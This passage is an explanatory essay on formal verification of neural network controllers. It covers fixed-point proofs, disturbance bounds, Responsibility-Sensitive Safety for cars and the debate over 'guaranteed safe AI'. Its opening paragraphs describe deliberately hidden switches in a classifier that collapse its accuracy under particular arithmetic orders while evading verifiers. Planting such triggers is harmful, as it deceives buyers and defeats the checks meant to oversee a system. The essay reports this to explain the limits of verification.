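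An engineer may not know which order of operations the chip will use. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes a digit classifier with hidden switches that reacted to the precision or order of its additions. When a switch was triggered, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. One network failed on a graphics processor when it handled one image at a time but worked when it handled ten at a time. Each of the ten verifier set-ups in the paper's tests missed at least two of the four switches.

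These switches were deliberate, so they matter most to a company that buys a network from a supplier it doesn't trust. One defence would be to verify the program that runs on the chip instead of the idealised network. However, when Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, the verifiers returned correct results for an average of only 11% and incorrect results for 3%.

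### Carrying a proof into fixed-point code

Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number with a set number of binary places, which makes rounding errors easier to bound. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) used it in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* to extend VerSAILLE's proofs, which hold for unlimited time, to code that can run on a chip.

Their simplest example is a robot at distance p from a wall that chooses a new speed v every T seconds. A rule that allows any speed from zero up to p/T is safe in exact arithmetic. At the wall, though, the only permitted speed is zero, and any rounding error that makes it positive causes a collision. The solution is to let the robot reverse; braking earlier doesn't help, because the same error can recur at every step until the robot reaches the wall.

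The researchers treat this as a game in which the controller chooses a command and an opponent changes it by up to δ. A rule is robust if the controller always has a choice that keeps the machine safe, whatever the opponent does. For the robot that can reverse, the network verifier then has to prove that

p − T(π(p) + ε) ≥ 0 whenever p ≥ 0 and |ε| ≤ δ.

A separate tool chooses how many bits to give each number so that the total rounding error stays below δ. In the robot example, the proof allowed an error of 0.25, while ordinary 32-bit code had an error of at most 0.0000054. The tool could therefore use 17 bits or fewer, which cut the estimated computing time from 68 clock cycles to 30.

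Teuber and colleagues also tested a cruise-control network with 256 neurons. The safety rule from earlier work failed the robustness test because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. After revising the rule, they proved the network safe with errors of up to 1.0 in its acceleration command. Allowing for the error increased verification time from 2 to 9 minutes, and generating the code took about an hour and a half. Two networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend also passed.

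In networks with memory, internal values can also grow until they no longer fit the number format. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) proposes keeping those values inside a safe set during operation. Engineers can therefore largely solve the rounding problem for small controllers, but large driving models have no closed-loop proof to preserve in code.

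### When the machine differs from the model

The braking car's barrier rule has the same weakness as the robot's. On the boundary it allows only full braking, so brakes that are even slightly weaker than expected break the proof. Engineers can allow for this by adding a disturbance w to the plant:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t), with w_t in a stated set W.

Akinwande and colleagues include the set of allowed disturbances, W, in their definition of the system, so a proof for one set does not cover a larger one. To stay safe for all time, the system needs a set of safe states where, from each state, some command keeps it in the set under every disturbance in W. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) explains that a controller must reject any command that could lead to a dead end under some allowed disturbance. Enlarging W can rule out more commands but cannot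 allow new ones, so the safe set shrinks or stays the same.

For the plant x′ = 2x + u + w, with command u between −1 and 1 and disturbance w, a controller can keep x between −1 and 1 forever if w is always zero. If w can be anywhere between −W and W, the edge r of the safe set must satisfy 2r − 1 + W ≤ r, so r is at most 1 − W. With W = 0.25, the set extends to 0.75. Once W exceeds 0.5, no safe set exists, because repeated disturbances can push the state out of [−1, 1] from any starting point.

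For the braking car, suppose engineers can guarantee only a minimum deceleration under full braking:

| Guaranteed deceleration | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Share of the starting region where stopping is certain to be possible |
|---|---|---|
| 7.93 m/s² | 25 m | 68% |
| 6 m/s² | 33 m | 60% |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | 49% |
| 2 m/s² | 100 m | 34% |

Measured tyre grip covers roughly this range. Typical friction coefficients are about 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.2 on packed snow, which limit deceleration to about 7.8 and 2.0 m/s². A proof that covers both surfaces would therefore apply to only half as many starting states as a proof for dry roads alone.

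Delay has a similar effect, because the car keeps moving while the network computes its command. A proof can account for a known delay if the state includes the commands that have not yet taken effect. Contact is harder to model because a robot's motion changes abruptly when it touches something or an object slips from its grip, as happened in the tests of whole-arm filters.

Hardware tests show what a machine has withstood, but it may meet worse conditions in use. For example, the wind tests on the four-legged robot don't establish whether it would withstand a stronger gust. Even if a car decelerates at more than 6 m/s² in all of 1,000 independent braking tests, up to 0.3% of similar stops could still fall short, at 95% confidence. That bound no longer applies once the brakes wear, because later stops are no longer similar to the tests.

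### Who decides what counts as safe?

Even with a perfect model, someone has to decide what the proof should show. For driving, the best-known proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. RSS requires that a car never cause a collision, an idea based on the legal duty to take reasonable care. They reject the stricter requirement that a car never be in a collision, because a car with traffic on every side can't escape if another car swerves into it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay parked.

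When one car follows another, the minimum safe gap is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time, then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

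Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The gap must be at least 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.3, or about 39 m.

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond within ρ seconds and keep braking at b_min or harder until it stops or the gap is safe again. The proof is by induction. Each dangerous period begins at a safe gap, and the formula ensures no collision before the period ends. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof of the rule for cars travelling in the same lane.

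The proof holds only if other drivers behave as it assumes. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the rear car needs a gap of about 50 m, so it could keep the 39 m that the rule requires and still crash. Assuming that the front car can stop instantly would remove this risk, but the required gap would grow to 95 m, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the assumed values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Regulators can calculate the consequences of each choice, but they still have to judge how much risk people should bear for smoother traffic.

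A specification can also omit a case. The natural rule of blaming the rear car in a rear-end collision gives the wrong answer if the front car rolled backwards down a hill. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noticed this and refined their definitions, but a verifier could not have found the omission, because it checks only the statement it is given. They also added a rule that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another, even when someone else created the danger.

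Critics have focused on the physical values in the formula. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that because road conditions vary so much, it is hard to guarantee safety and still leave a car free enough to drive usefully. In the example above, suppose the rear car is on a slippery patch and can brake at only 3 m/s², while the front car can still brake at 8 m/s². The required gap triples to 119 m. Engineers could set different values for different conditions, but the car might then use the wrong ones.

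This criticism limits what RSS can guarantee, but RSS is still useful. Its assumptions are explicit, and it can check plans from any driving system, including an end-to-end network, if something else supplies accurate distances and speeds. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving software that runs outside the car, where communication can add to the response time. In the first example, each extra 0.1 s of response time adds about 4 m to the gap.

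### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers want to use proofs of this kind for AI in general. David Dalrymple and colleagues' *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes three components. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. The paper also ranks world models on a scale. The lowest level is no model, and the second is a trained black-box simulator. The image generators used to verify vision-based controllers are at the second level.

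Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to show that the Perseverance Mars lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but this did not prove that the lander would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of Mars mission failure to software. Modelling biological threats would be far harder. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson adds that a correct proof doesn't show that a physical machine is the one the proof describes. The classifier that failed or worked depending on how many images it handled at once is an example of this problem.

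A reply on the Alignment Forum calls parts of this a straw man. It says the proposals include narrower goals that would not require simulating a human body, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. Zac Hatfield-Dodds is more sceptical. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says the broader biological proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

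Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, replied in the comments on the LessWrong version of Dickson's post. He argued that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, so they don't have to verify every possible system. He added that the physical laws behind everyday events are known. Other commenters answered that engineers usually rely on approximations and measurements specific to each application, since calculating from fundamental physics is impractical. One asked how anyone could specify that a program must never trigger an unknown fault in a stranger's database server.

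Omohundro also cited forecasts that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI has reached that level, and Murray used AI to develop the machine-checked proofs about rounding. This makes proofs easier to produce, but Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proving. His doubts were about modelling the world and specifying what is safe.

Work from 2026 does not settle that disagreement. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that a world model must also cover people's social and mental worlds, and that its builders should use symbolic methods or conventional software so that they can prove things about it. This would rule out learned image generators, and vision-based controllers have no good replacement for them on a real street. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews the field and concludes that accurate predictions are not enough to establish safety,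 because errors can also enter through memory, planning and feedback.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues identified a related problem in 2017. A simulator that correctly predicts the accident rate of one driving policy may be wrong about the next if the new policy makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers in a way nobody modelled. Retraining the network may therefore invalidate a model of how people react to the car, even though a proof about the brakes still holds.

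Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, partly because even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone does not establish such a limit, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete, yet current tools answer most questions in verification competitions.

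Advocates and skeptics of formal proofs disagree less about controllers than the wider dispute suggests. Dickson expects formal methods to make cars and drones safer through proofs about approximate models. Bounding a stopping distance requires a few measured quantities, not a simulation of the whole world. The proofs become less reliable as more of the outcome depends on people, weather and objects that the model leaves out.

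Engineers can also check some assumptions while the machine is running, as the guaranteed safe AI proposal recommends. *Slow Down, Move Over* includes monitors that compare a simulated car's motion with the formal model. A real car could compare its measured deceleration with the expected value whenever it brakes, but the warning has to come while the car still has room to stop with the weaker brakes.
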